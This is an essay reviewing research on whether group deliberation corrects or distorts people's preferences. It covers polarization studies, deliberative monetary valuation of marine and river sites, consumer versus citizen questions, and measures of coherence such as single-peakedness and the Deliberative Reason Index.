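In the best-known demonstration with political questions, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited about sixty people in Colorado and formed five groups of liberals from Boulder and five of conservatives from Colorado Springs. Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after discussing an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

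Because the answers were anonymous, most people probably meant what they wrote, but sincere answers could still be further from their considered preferences than the ones they gave before the discussion. Liberals and conservatives may want different things, and careful thought could in principle take them further apart. But the arguments for and against a climate treaty are the same in both towns, and it seems unlikely that each town happened to hear the ones that mattered. The experiment also can't separate the effect of arguments from that of social pressure, since a group of like-minded people has both a lopsided stock of arguments and a shared idea of what is admirable.

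### Ten minutes of chat about money

Ferreira and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the explanations. At a laboratory in Lyon, 240 people, mostly students, were randomly assigned to one of five positions in a group, from rich to poor. They then privately ranked seven ways of dividing money among the five. The most unequal division paid €26.50, €16, €11, €5 and €1.50, and the most equal paid everyone €11, which gave the group €5 less in total. The person in the middle position received €11 under every division, so had no money to gain or lose. Any participant's ranking could determine what the group received.

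In 35 of the groups, the members then talked for ten minutes by written chat. They ranked the divisions again for the same group, and a third time for a new group whose members they had not talked to. Members of the other 13 groups did not talk to each other. They learned how many people in their group had preferred each division, and spent the ten minutes alone writing an essay on the arguments for and against.

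The table shows how egalitarian the average ranking was, from 0 for the least egalitarian order to 1 for the most.

| Participants | First ranking | Second ranking, same group | Third ranking, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Chat, rich positions | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chat, middle position | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Chat, poor positions | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
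| Essay, everyone | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Ferreira and colleagues split the chat groups' rise of 0.19 into three parts.

- Social identity, or attachment to the people one has talked to, should fade when the group changes. They credit it with the drop from the second ranking to the third, which is 0.09.
- Social comparison needs only knowledge of what others chose, so they credit it with the rise in the essay groups, about 0.05.
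- Persuasion is the remainder, again about 0.05.

The effects of social comparison and persuasion are statistically significant only when combined. The split also assumes that the three effects can be added together and that people who have accepted an argument for equality do not need to hear it again before applying it to strangers. If they do, some of the effect attributed to attachment was persuasion that wore off. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figures as suggestive.

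The contrast between positions is better supported. People in the rich positions became much more generous toward those they had chatted with, but lost most of that generosity minutes later when the money would go to others. People in the middle position changed their minds and kept their new views. They had nothing at stake, so they could treat the matter as a question about fairness, whose answer also applies to a new group.

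The rich members' second ranking was not obviously a distortion. A person can sincerely care more about people she has met, and each ranking may accurately reflect her preferences about the people it concerned. The second ranking becomes a problem when someone uses it as a guide to her views on strangers. When a council closes a street, it affects a whole city, but the resident has met only ten of its people.

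In the chats, groups produced an average of more than five different arguments about equality and fairness, but only 0.5 about efficiency. Participants moved further toward equality when there were more arguments about fairness, up to a point, and less far when someone had argued for the larger total. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that participants conformed to the majority, because groups moved toward equality whatever most of their members had first preferred.

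### Fishers on the Meta River

A study from Colombia appears at first to show that group discussion creates no social pressure. *Going along with the crowd?* (Vargas and Diaz, 2017) asked fishers on the Meta River how much they would add to their monthly electricity bill to repair the damage a dredging project would do to fish habitats. Interviewers questioned 99 fishers alone, and another 55 first discussed the project in six groups with a neutral facilitator. The groups did not have to agree, and members answered individually and anonymously. Fishers interviewed alone would pay $3.23 on average, and those in the groups $6.09.

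To test for conformity, Vargas and Diaz drew artificial groups at random from the fishers who had answered alone. If members of the real groups had conformed, their answers should have varied less than those in the artificial groups. The average variance was 8.35 in the real groups and 9.72 in the artificial ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vargas and Diaz conclude that social pressure did not drive the higher figure.

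Six groups are too few for much confidence in that conclusion. Sums of money also tend to vary more as they get larger, yet the real groups had nearly double the average of the artificial ones and no more variance. Relative to the average, the typical spread was about half as large in the real groups, which looks more like convergence than a lack of it. The real groups' averages also differed more from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on a logarithmic scale compared with 0.4, although this difference was not significant either. Recruitment, rather than discussion, may explain the higher sum, since a fishers' association invited the people who joined the discussions, while interviewers found the others through personal referrals.

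### The record of the Deliberative Polls

Luskin and colleagues offer the broadest reply to Sunstein. They examined every small group on every issue in 21 Deliberative Polls, a total of 2,601 pairs of group and issue, and tested for three patterns that social dynamics should produce.

- Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinion within a group.
- Polarization is a move of the group's average toward the nearer end of the scale.
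- Domination is a move of the group's average toward the initial average of its male, better-educated or richer members.

Homogenization, polarization and domination by the advantaged were neither strong nor routine. Views within the groups became slightly more alike, but on average the groups moved slightly toward the middle of the scale and slightly away from the views of the advantaged.

Luskin and colleagues warn that whether opinions converge or diverge does not by itself show whether people gave in to social pressure. People may arrive with opinions that one-sided media and like-minded friends have already pushed apart. Weighing the merits would then bring them closer together by correcting that distortion. If they instead arrive clustered around the middle because they have never thought about the issue, good discussion would spread them out.

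Their result rules out the general tendency that Sunstein's "law" of group polarization would predict, but each table could still have a large influence on its members. If half of the tables that start at 4 finish at 3 and the other half finish at 5, the average polarization is zero, even though every participant's answer depends on where she sat. The slight homogenization could also have little to do with discussion, since the control groups in the Meta polls converged too. The research team includes Fishkin, who has a stake in the method.

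Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023) reviewed eighty papers on deliberation and polarization. According to Goyal and colleagues, the review found a roughly even split between reports of an increase in polarization and reports of a decrease. The results may differ partly because researchers define polarization in at least nine ways. The Colorado groups, for example, moved toward the extremes while the views within each group became more alike. A researcher who measured the groups' averages would report an increase in polarization, while one who measured the spread within each group would report a decrease.

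### Why the studies disagree

The designs also differ in ways that ought to matter.

| Study | Who sat together | Moderator or facilitator | Joint decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | like-minded people | no | yes | moved toward the extremes |
| Midwestern students | liberals and conservatives | no | yes | no polarization |
| Lyon chat groups | people with opposed interests | no | no | moved toward equality |
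| Colombian fishers | people with one livelihood | yes | no | no significant group effects |
| Deliberative Polls | a random mix | yes | no | no routine polarization |

Participants in all five studies gave their final answers privately, so privacy can't explain why only one study found clear polarization. The most useful comparison is between the Colorado groups and Neblo's groups, because both lacked a moderator and had to look for a joint position. Neblo's groups, which contained people from both sides, did not polarize. This suggests that the mix of opinions matters more than the moderator, although two studies of different people in different years can't prove it. A moderator and a balanced briefing probably help by supplying arguments that a one-sided group would lack.

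Random assignment usually produces a mix of opinions at each table, but less reliably when the public leans heavily one way. If 80 per cent of the city dislikes the plan, about 7 per cent of randomly drawn tables of twelve will contain nobody who likes it, as will about 26 per cent of tables of six. An organiser who has everyone's first ratings could prevent this by placing at least two supporters at each table.

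### Telling the routes apart

Letting people answer privately is the most familiar safeguard against social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was the same length as a standard line. When everyone else named the same wrong line, participants gave that answer about a third of the time, but far less often if they could write their answers down. Privacy removes the need to pretend but doesn't remove the group's influence, since the rich participants in Lyon were generous even in private.

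Asking participants again in different company can help separate the effect of arguments from that of social pressure. If a resident who rated a plan 4 after discussion at her table gives the same rating when she expects to discuss it with strangers from another table, loyalty to her own table is unlikely to be the cause. Silent participants' ratings are also useful because these participants heard the arguments without taking a public position they might feel bound to defend.

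The most revealing check is whether the outcome depends on which table people join. When organisers assign people at random, the tables differ only by chance at first, so any larger difference at the end must come from what happened at the tables. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used this idea to develop a statistical method for a large American experiment on fiscal policy. They measured how the make-up of each table changed its members' views, and the pattern did not fit group polarization.

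A council could make a simple estimate of how much random assignment to tables affects revised ratings. If twenty tables have ten people each, and revised ratings at a table scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 2, chance alone would give the table averages a standard deviation of 2/√10, or 0.63. If the council finds 1.0 instead, the excess is √(1.0² − 0.63²), or about 0.8 points. That is how far the table assignment typically shifted a participant's rating. The error in the revised ratings is at least this large, since nobody's considered preference includes the effect of being randomly assigned to a particular table.

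If people's revised preferences depend on which group they were in, something went wrong, but that doesn't show whether arguments or social pressure caused it. *Exploring group dynamics in deliberative choice experiments*, a study of forest valuation in Saxony, found that a group's initial mix of preferences affected both the variety of arguments its members exchanged and what they were later willing to pay. Either the arguments or social pressure could explain the effect on willingness to pay.

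To separate the effects of arguments and social pressure, the council would have to test them on different people. It could write up the arguments from the resident's table, without names or numbers, and give them to a random group of people who stayed at home. Another random group would learn only that eight out of ten people at the table disliked the plan. If the first group changed their views as much as the table did and the second group didn't change theirs, the council could attribute the table's change to its arguments. It would then only need to ask whether those arguments were right.

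## From what I want to what we should do

Even a sound argument can change a person's answer without correcting it. The resident's 7 and her 4 could both be accurate if she first rated how well the plan would suit her and later rated what the council should do. She would still enjoy the quiet just as much, and she might have given the plan a 4 at the start if an interviewer had asked her what was best for the city.

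The philosopher Mark Sagoff made this distinction familiar in environmental policy. He argued that people pursue what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, but judge what is right or best for the community when they act as citizens. He once asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley in its wild state, and many more would have gone to the resort. But when he asked whether the government was right to let Disney build there, nearly all said no. An economist who looked only at where the students would spend their money would conclude that they favoured the resort. Sagoff thought it was a mistake to price their opposition like any other desire, because it was a judgement they could give reasons for.

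A consumer's answer, in this sense, need not be selfish. Kenter, Reed and Fazey (2016), in *The Deliberative Value Formation model*, separate whom a value serves from its scale. The resident may want the street open for her father's sake, which is a concern for someone else but not a judgement about the city. To illustrate scale, they describe someone who would pay £10 herself for cleaner water and also thinks the local council should invest £1 million in a treatment plant, two sums that can't be worked out from each other.

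### Two aims for a valuation workshop

In deliberative monetary valuation, people discuss a public good in workshops before they say how much they would pay for it. The fishers on the Meta River took part in a valuation of this kind.

Researchers disagree about what the discussion is for. In *Beyond rationality towards reasonableness*, Bartosz Bartkowski describes two ways of combining surveys with deliberation. In one, participants discuss the good being valued and have time to think, then each fills in a questionnaire, and the analyst adds up the amounts they give. In the other, the group seeks agreement on a common figure. Orchard-Webb, Kenter and colleagues take the collective approach in *Deliberative Democratic Monetary Valuation to implement the Ecosystem Approach*, eliciting a "social willingness to pay", the amount participants think society should spend.

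An organiser who wants to know what a reef is worth to each diver should stop the group from drifting into what divers in general owe the reef, but one who wants a collective judgement should encourage that discussion. Kenter, Reed and Fazey compare two earlier studies of nature conservation schemes in similar settings. In the study with only superficial discussion, participants felt that their willingness to pay reflected their true values. After deeper discussion in the other study, most felt unable to say what their values were without weighing ethics and wider policy with other people, and they proposed a democratic debate instead of a price.

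### From principles to a figure

Kenter, Reed and Fazey model how a discussion leads someone to a figure. The chain runs roughly as follows.

1. People hold transcendental values, which are principles and life goals that apply across situations, such as honesty, enjoyment or peace. Many of these lie dormant until something brings them to mind.
2. People have beliefs about the case in hand, including what an action would lead to, who is responsible and whether they can make any difference.
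3. From their values and beliefs, they draw conclusions about what someone should do.
4. These conclusions shape their contextual values, meaning how much this particular reef or street matters to them.
5. They express the contextual values as a sum, a rating or a vote.

Someone who cares deeply about nature may refuse to give money to protect a species because she doubts that it is in danger or thinks someone else is responsible. A discussion can change her answer by changing either belief, or by reminding her of a value she had not connected with the case. Kenter, Reed and Fazey think a short event is much less likely to change transcendental values such as her care for nature.

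At the third step, the organiser can have participants ask what they should do to maximise their own welfare or what ought to happen. The choice matters because the same person, with the same values and beliefs, may answer the two questions differently.

The model lists a shift from "consumer" to "citizen" values as one possible outcome, which Kenter, Reed and Fazey group with a growing sense of responsibility for others. These are better kept separate, because a resident who comes to care more about the schoolchildren has changed, and may want different things for herself, while a resident who only starts to answer on behalf of the city has not changed. The model also allows opposite outcomes, such as more trust or less, and openness to other people's values or entrenchment. It is therefore a good checklist for designing a workshop, but it allows too many outcomes to predict what a workshop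 will do.

### Divers and anglers

In *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*, Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016) asked the same British divers and sea anglers both a personal and a collective question about new marine protected areas. Ninety-five people filled in an online survey and a few months later attended one of eleven workshops of about four hours. At five stages they valued four imaginary sites, which differed in seabed, wildlife, access and fishing rules.

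For the personal question, each participant said how much they would give in a single donation to a local trust that would protect the site. For the collective question, participants acted as representatives of their fellow divers or anglers. They discussed what would be "a fair donation to ask anglers and divers" and then agreed on a sum or voted. The workshop began with information about marine life and policy. Halfway through, participants told stories about their favourite places at sea and picked from a long list the five values that mattered most to them.

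| Stage | What came before | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing (online survey) | own donation | £8.86 |
| 2 | information | own donation | £9.22 |
| 3 | information | fair donation | £5.72 |
| 4 | information, stories and values | own donation | £7.28 |
| 5 | information, stories and values | fair donation | £4.30 |

The final figure is 51 per cent below the first, but most of the drop came when the question changed. The average fell by £1.58 between stages 1 and 4, which used the same question, and by another £2.98, nearly two-thirds of the total, between stages 4 and 5. A diver can say without contradiction that she would give £7 herself and that £4 is a fair amount to ask of everyone, since some others earn less than she does.

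Participants' discussions fit this interpretation. They thought it wrong to ask people for a large donation toward a site that some of them could not reach, and in the last stage they marked down sites accessible only by boat or only from the shore. Changes in their broader values fit it less well. On a scale from −1 to 8, the importance they gave to the self-interested values of authority and influence fell from 2.86 to 2.25, but the importance they gave to altruistic values such as equality also fell, from 4.85 to 4.46. A turn toward the common good should have raised altruistic values, if it changed them at all.

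The design also changed both the question and who answered it, since individuals said what they would give and groups agreed on a fair donation. Participants had already valued the same sites individually before the group discussion, so they had more time to find fault with the sites. The £2.98 therefore combines the effects of the wording, the joint decision and the extra time.

Kenter and colleagues excluded everyone who gave a protest or strategic answer at any stage, which removed 45 per cent of the participants and left 52 people. The typical protest was that the money should come from elsewhere, such as taxes. The share giving this answer rose from 15 per cent in the online survey to 26 per cent after the information session. Someone who thinks taxes should pay for marine conservation has answered as a citizen, arguably more clearly than anyone who named a sum. The analysis may therefore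 have left out some of the people who moved furthest from answering as consumers.

### Does the link with well-being support the lower figures?

In the online survey, participants had also rated statements about what their favourite sites did for them, such as "Visiting these sites clears my head". A participant's average rating on this five-point well-being scale did not predict how much she would donate at any stage, but it did predict the fair donation she voted for. In the last stage, each extra point went with a fair donation about 38 per cent higher, compared with about 1 per cent in the online survey. (The analysis adds £1 to every sum so that it can take logarithms.) Kenter and colleagues conclude that the group figures may reflect people's welfare better than the original ones.

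The well-being ratings came from the earlier survey, so people were not coached into this agreement at the workshop. But a correlation shows only that people who score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other. If every participant had voted for twice as much in the last stage, the correlation would have been about as strong. It therefore gives no reason to think £4.30 is a better figure than £8.86.

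The link is also hard to explain if the fair donation is a citizen's judgement. A diver who gets a great deal from the sea has a reason to give more herself, but it is less obvious why she should think it fair to ask more of others. Perhaps she assumes they enjoy it as much as she does, in which case her experience as a consumer still shapes her answer to the collective question.

Kenter and colleagues credit the stories and the discussion of values for the link, and at one point they write that it appeared only in the fair donations made afterwards. But their regression results include a significant link of similar size at stage 3, before anyone had told a story. The group question therefore seems a more likely cause than the storytelling. About a third of the group answers were consensus figures, so participants' answers were not independent. Kenter and colleagues acknowledge that their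 model does not account for this, which probably makes the link look more certain than it is.

Most participants wanted decision-makers to use the workshop figures, and most of those who did preferred the group's figures to the individual ones. That is a good reason to use the fair donation when setting a common charge, but it does not show that anyone misstated what they would give. The trust could test the personal answers by collecting donations. If divers gave about £9, those answers would have been accurate, and the divers could still think £4.30 was fair.

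### Group decisions that earlier preferences did not predict

Another approach is to test whether a group's decision could have come from combining what its members wanted beforehand. Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation*, did this with seven groups that had to agree on the value of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. In five groups, none of the rules the researchers tried could produce the group's decision from members' preferences before the discussion. Rules based on whole rankings or broad consensus could produce it from the preferences members stated afterwards.

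An invented example shows why the rule matters. Five people rank three plans for the street. Three put full closure first, school-hours closure second and no closure last. The other two put school-hours closure first, no closure second and full closure last. Full closure beats school-hours closure by three to two in a majority vote. But if each first place earns two points and each second place one, school-hours closure wins by seven points to six. Murphy and colleagues found that the groups' decisions resembled the result of a points count more than that of a majority vote.

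A companion paper, *A novel deliberative multicriteria evaluation approach*, describes eleven panels of residents in New Hampshire's upper Merrimack River watershed. The organisers asked them to act as "trustees" for future generations while weighing ten ecosystem services, and all but one panel reached agreement. Someone who weighs clean water against recreation first for herself and then as a trustee can give different answers without changing what she wants. But the panels also heard from scientific experts, so new information could also explain a change in answers.

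Most participants in Murphy and colleagues' study did not believe that their preferences had changed substantially, although their answers had. They may have wanted the same things as before but started answering a different question, about what the group should do. They may also have misremembered their earlier preferences, because people often recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

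### Do personal answers change less?

If people often change their answers because they start to answer for the community, questions that remain personal should produce smaller changes. Research on health offers a partial test. To decide how to spend money on treatment, health economists ask people how bad it would be to live with various conditions. In the "standard gamble", a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that results in either full health or death. If the lowest chance of full health she would accept is 80 per cent, her value for the condition is 0.8.

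Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues trained fifteen people in this technique and brought them together five times over six months. The participants valued 41 health scenarios individually, discussed them and could then revise their valuations. They revised only 3.6 per cent.

The procedure favoured small changes, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that personal preferences resist discussion. Each participant had about an hour of individual training, and the organisers stressed that nobody had to take other people's views into account. Participants also kept their original values unless they changed them, whereas people in a Deliberative Poll fill in a new questionnaire. Many of the controls in the Meta polls changed their answers without discussion, so a new questionnaire might have produced more changes here too.

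In another British study, *Effect of Reflection and Deliberation on Health State Values*, 57 people valued health conditions before and after a group exercise. They used the time trade-off, in which people judge how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in worse health. Individual values changed a lot, but the increases and decreases cancelled out, so the averages stayed about the same. Random error would produce the same pattern, so reflection may not explain much of the change.

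The 24 members of the Dutch Citizen Forum spent three weekends discussing which treatments basic health insurance should cover, using eight cases. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, which draws on interviews with eight members before and after the forum, reports that participants became more aware of how complex the decisions were and came to accept that resources are limited. Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, reports that they considered it unavoidable for the cost of treatments to play a role. They seem to have moved from asking whether a treatment helps the patient toward also considering what it costs everyone who pays premiums.

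That interpretation needs some caution because the members had to rank the cases on the premise that insurance cannot or need not cover everything. After working under that premise for three weekends, they may have come to accept it because the task required them to. The interviews also don't provide a rate of change to compare with Stein and colleagues' 3.6 per cent.

The divers and anglers allow a more direct comparison, because the same people answered both kinds of question before and after the storytelling. Their own donations fell 21 per cent, from £9.22 to £7.28, and the fair donation fell 25 per cent, from £5.72 to £4.30. The difference between those percentages means little with only 52 people and a different set of sites the second time. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the people in rich positions, who had money to lose, at first moved further than those with nothing at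 stake. The evidence so far does not support a general rule that personal answers change less than public ones.

### The economists' objection

Many economists would object that a fair donation is not a preference in their sense. In cost-benefit analysis, a person's willingness to pay is the most she could pay for a good without ending up worse off. Because each sum measures one person's gain, an analyst can add these sums and compare the total with the cost. An answer given on behalf of the community does not measure the speaker's own gain, so adding such answers can produce nonsense.

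Suppose a plan costs £80 and would give each of ten neighbours a benefit worth £6. The benefits total £60, so the plan is not worth its cost. After a discussion, each neighbour raises her stated value to £9 because she is glad that the others will benefit. The total is now £90, so the council goes ahead and charges everyone £8. Each neighbour has paid £8 for a benefit worth £6, so all ten are £2 worse off and no one has a gain to the others to be glad about.

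Bartkowski's reply, as his title suggests, is to judge answers by whether they are reasonable rather than by the usual economic standard of rationality. Amartya Sen made a well-known argument for a broader standard in the 1970s. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's good fortune makes someone happier, from commitment, where she does what she thinks right even if it leaves her worse off. A diver who votes for the donation she thinks fair may be acting from commitment, which is not irrational.

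This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that citizens' judgements are just confused preferences. It does not solve the problem of adding them up, because ten reasonable judgements about the neighbourhood are not ten separate benefits. A council that wants a cost-benefit total needs the consumers' answers, but one that wants the citizens' judgement can count their answers as votes or ask the group to agree on one figure, much as Orchard-Webb and colleagues do. Kenter and colleagues suggest that the fair donation might be a more realistic estimate of welfare, but they would have to show that it measures what each person gains.

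### Asking both questions

A council can avoid much of this confusion by asking each participant two questions before the weekend and again after it. The first is how much she wants the street closed, thinking only of her own household. The second is how good the closure would be for the city as a whole. The table gives three invented sets of answers for the resident.

| What happened | Own household, before | Own household, after | City, before | City, after |
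|---|---|---|---|---|
| She answered a different question | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| She changed her mind about the city | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| She changed her mind about her own interests | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

If the council had asked a single vague question, she could have answered 7 and then 4 in all three cases. Asking both questions would tell the council whether to look for a reason behind the change, and whether that reason concerned her household or the city.

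Asking both questions at the start draws attention to the distinction and may lead people to think about the city before the event begins. To check for this, the council could split participants at random into three groups. One would answer only the household question, another only the city question, and the third only a vague question, each before and after the event. If average answers to the household and city questions stay the same but answers to the vague question change, people have probably come to interpret the vague question differently. The questionnaire should also let participants reply that someone else ought to pay, and the council should count this as an answer.

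## Whether revised preferences are more coherent

The council can check whether the resident's answers on Sunday fit together better than her earlier ones, even though nobody can compare her 4 with her considered preference. Coherence is how well preferences fit one another and the reasons people give for them. Researchers can measure it without deciding which policy is right. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) explain why they preferred coherence to other measures. Scores for respectful and well-justified speech don't show whether anyone weighed what they heard. Judging a group's conclusions against the truth requires an outsider who knows the truth. Counting changes of opinion doesn't distinguish deliberation from group polarization, which also changes opinions.

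If a person's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. Random scatter produces contradictions, so fewer contradictions suggest less scatter. A bias that shifts all the answers together, however, leaves them as consistent as before.

### Consistency within one person

The simplest test of coherence is whether someone's preferences are circular, as when they prefer full closure to closure in school hours, closure in school hours to no closure, and no closure to full closure. With only three options, this test is easy to pass. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and only two are circular, so someone who tossed a coin for each comparison would pass three times out of four. With five options, they would pass only about 12 per cent of the time.

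People also become more consistent without group discussion. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, Cornell students did so when they saw the conflicts in their own choices. A council therefore needs a control group that does not deliberate before it attributes more consistent answers to discussion.

A person can also be consistent by ignoring most of what she cares about. If the resident tires of the questionnaire and always picks the cheapest plan, her answers will never be circular, but they will take no account of her father.

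### A cycle among three voters

A group can be incoherent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three plans for the street.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | full closure | school hours | no closure |
| B | school hours | no closure | full closure |
| C | no closure | full closure | school hours |

A and C prefer full closure to school hours, A and B prefer school hours to no closure, and B and C prefer no closure to full closure. Every plan loses to another by two votes to one, so if the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Full closure wins if the council starts with school hours against no closure, but the street stays open if it starts with full closure against school hours.

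List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, study a solution that doesn't require the voters to agree. The plans can be ordered by how much traffic they keep out, from no closure to school hours to full closure. A ranking is single-peaked on this ordering if the person has one favourite and likes the other plans less the further they lie from it in either direction. A's and B's rankings are single-peaked, but C's is not, because she puts the middle plan last.

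If C came to see the question as how much traffic to keep out, she might rank no closure first, school hours second and full closure third. School hours would then beat full closure with the votes of B and C, and beat no closure with the votes of A and B. The cycle would disappear, although the three voters would still have three different favourites. School hours is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle of the ordering. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite always wins when everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same ordering.

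But C's original ranking may not have been a mistake. Perhaps she thought rules that change twice a day would confuse drivers and put children at risk, so either clear rule would be safer. If she dropped this view because everyone around her was talking about the amount of traffic, her preferences became less accurate even though the group's became more orderly. We can't detect this by measuring single-peakedness, because it describes a group. As List and colleagues point out, any one person's ranking is single-peaked on some ordering of the options, such as the ranking itself.

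### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

List calls the agreement that could produce this structure "meta-agreement", in which people agree on the dimension along which the options differ but still disagree about which is best. In an example about electricity, a group first comes to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Its members then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it.

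List and colleagues tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this structure, using rankings from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues. Their score is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. In the table of three voters, the score is two-thirds. If nobody ranks options as tied, two-thirds is also the lowest possible score with three options, and one-third is the lowest with four. The scores below are averages where there was more than one poll.

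| Issue | Polls | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 1 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity policies, Texas | 6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| New Haven airport | 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Australian head of state | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| British monarchy | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The score rose by 0.13 on average for the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but did not rise on average for the three well-known issues. List and colleagues expected this because they thought public debate would already have organised people's views on well-known issues. The British monarchy fits this explanation badly. Its score was 0.65 both before and after the weekend, slightly below the minimum for rankings without ties, so people's views on it had about as little of this structure as possible. The well-known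 and less well-known issues also started only about 0.04 apart, after a rough adjustment for the number of options. The difference in gains remains after the adjustment, but prior debate may not be the reason for it.

Participants' first choices became more concentrated on only four of the thirteen issues, so the gains did not come from people simply agreeing more. People who knew more at the end gained more, by an average of 0.15 compared with 0.05 for the rest. On the three prominent issues, the score rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the others. List and colleagues take this as a sign that participants learned and thought, rather than merely copying ready-made rankings from politicians. This is plausible, but well-informed people may also be the best at recognising which views go with their own side.

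The New Haven poll gives the best evidence that the event itself caused the change. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In both halves, most or all of the gain on tax sharing came around the time they discussed it. Neither repetition nor reading at home would produce that timing.

List and colleagues' results also show that single-peakedness may matter little to the outcome. On all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other in a majority vote before anyone deliberated. Deliberation therefore did not resolve a cycle over the winner in any of these groups, although it may have made one less likely. It did change the winning option on eight issues. The council would most like to know whether the new winners were closer to what people wanted, which the score doesn't measure.

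### The same structure without reasons

Computer simulations suggest that the usual account of this process is too simple. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, modelled people who revise their rankings rationally during deliberation. The simulated groups tended to move toward single-plateaued preferences, a looser structure in which several neighbouring options may tie for a person's first place. Rad and Roy argue that when people can express indifference, this structure, rather than single-peakedness, makes coherent group decisions possible. They also argue that meta-agreement doesn't explain how it arises.

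But they also found that when the simulated people were strongly biased toward their own opinions, deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences instead of removing them. A group with this bias might therefore do better by voting before deliberating, if real people resemble the simulated ones.

In *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis that replicates part of this work, Sahrani (2025) notes that Rad and Roy's model can bring a group closer to single-peakedness without representing meta-agreement at all. A rise in the score is therefore weak evidence that people have come to see the issue in the same way. An older simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), produced a similar effect through conformity. Its agents adopted the majority ranking among others with similar views. When they considered a wide enough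 range of others, majority cycles became rarer and fewer rankings survived.

Conformity can remove cycles in a model, but data are needed to tell whether it did so in practice. In the Deliberative Polls, first choices generally became less concentrated, whereas simple herding would have made them more concentrated.

### Comparing reasons with choices

Single-peakedness concerns only how people rank the options. Niemeyer and Veri's Deliberative Reason Index also takes their reasons into account. Participants sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a set of policy options, usually fewer than ten. The statements, called considerations, include both values and beliefs about facts. For the citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, one statement was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another was that the road's most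 important use was tourism. The options ranged from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it.

The index assumes that two people should differ in what they want about as much as they differ in how they see the issue. Niemeyer and John Dryzek call the underlying agreement meta-consensus. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, summarises its three forms as agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options are acceptable. People can agree in any of these ways without choosing the same option.

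For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates two correlations. One, c, compares their considerations, and the other, p, compares their rankings of the options. Each is 1 if the two people's rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index in a form equivalent to this:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |c − p| over all pairs)

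Suppose the resident ranks four options for the street in this order: school-hours closure, one-way traffic, no closure, full closure. With four options, p is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. A neighbour swaps the middle two, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and p is 0.8. A teacher ranks one-way traffic first, then full closure, school-hours closure and no closure, so the sum is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 and p is 0. A cyclist ranks full closure first, then one-way traffic, school-hours closure and no closure, so p is −0.4. The values of c in the table are invented.

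| The resident and | c | p | Gap | Score, 1 − 2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the neighbour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| the teacher | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| the cyclist | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The resident and the teacher give much the same reasons but reach unrelated conclusions, so they get a low score. The resident and the cyclist get the highest possible score because they disagree about the options exactly as much as about the reasons. The group's index is the average of all the pairs' scores. Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but it could in principle fall below −1, since two correlations can differ by as much as 2.

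Discussion might raise the score by making people explain surprising combinations of views. Niemeyer and colleagues imagine a trusted environmentalist who tells her group that she supports nuclear power. The others don't expect this of an environmentalist, so she explains that she now thinks climate change is the greater risk. They may still oppose nuclear power, but they can see which of her judgements differs from theirs.

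### Nineteen forums, then twenty-two

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 deliberative forums, 17 with ordinary citizens and two with stakeholders. These cases include two control groups. The index rose in 16 of the 19.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, wrote its own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
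| Uppsala, control group | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Australian jury on genome editing, control group | 0.43 | 0.45 |
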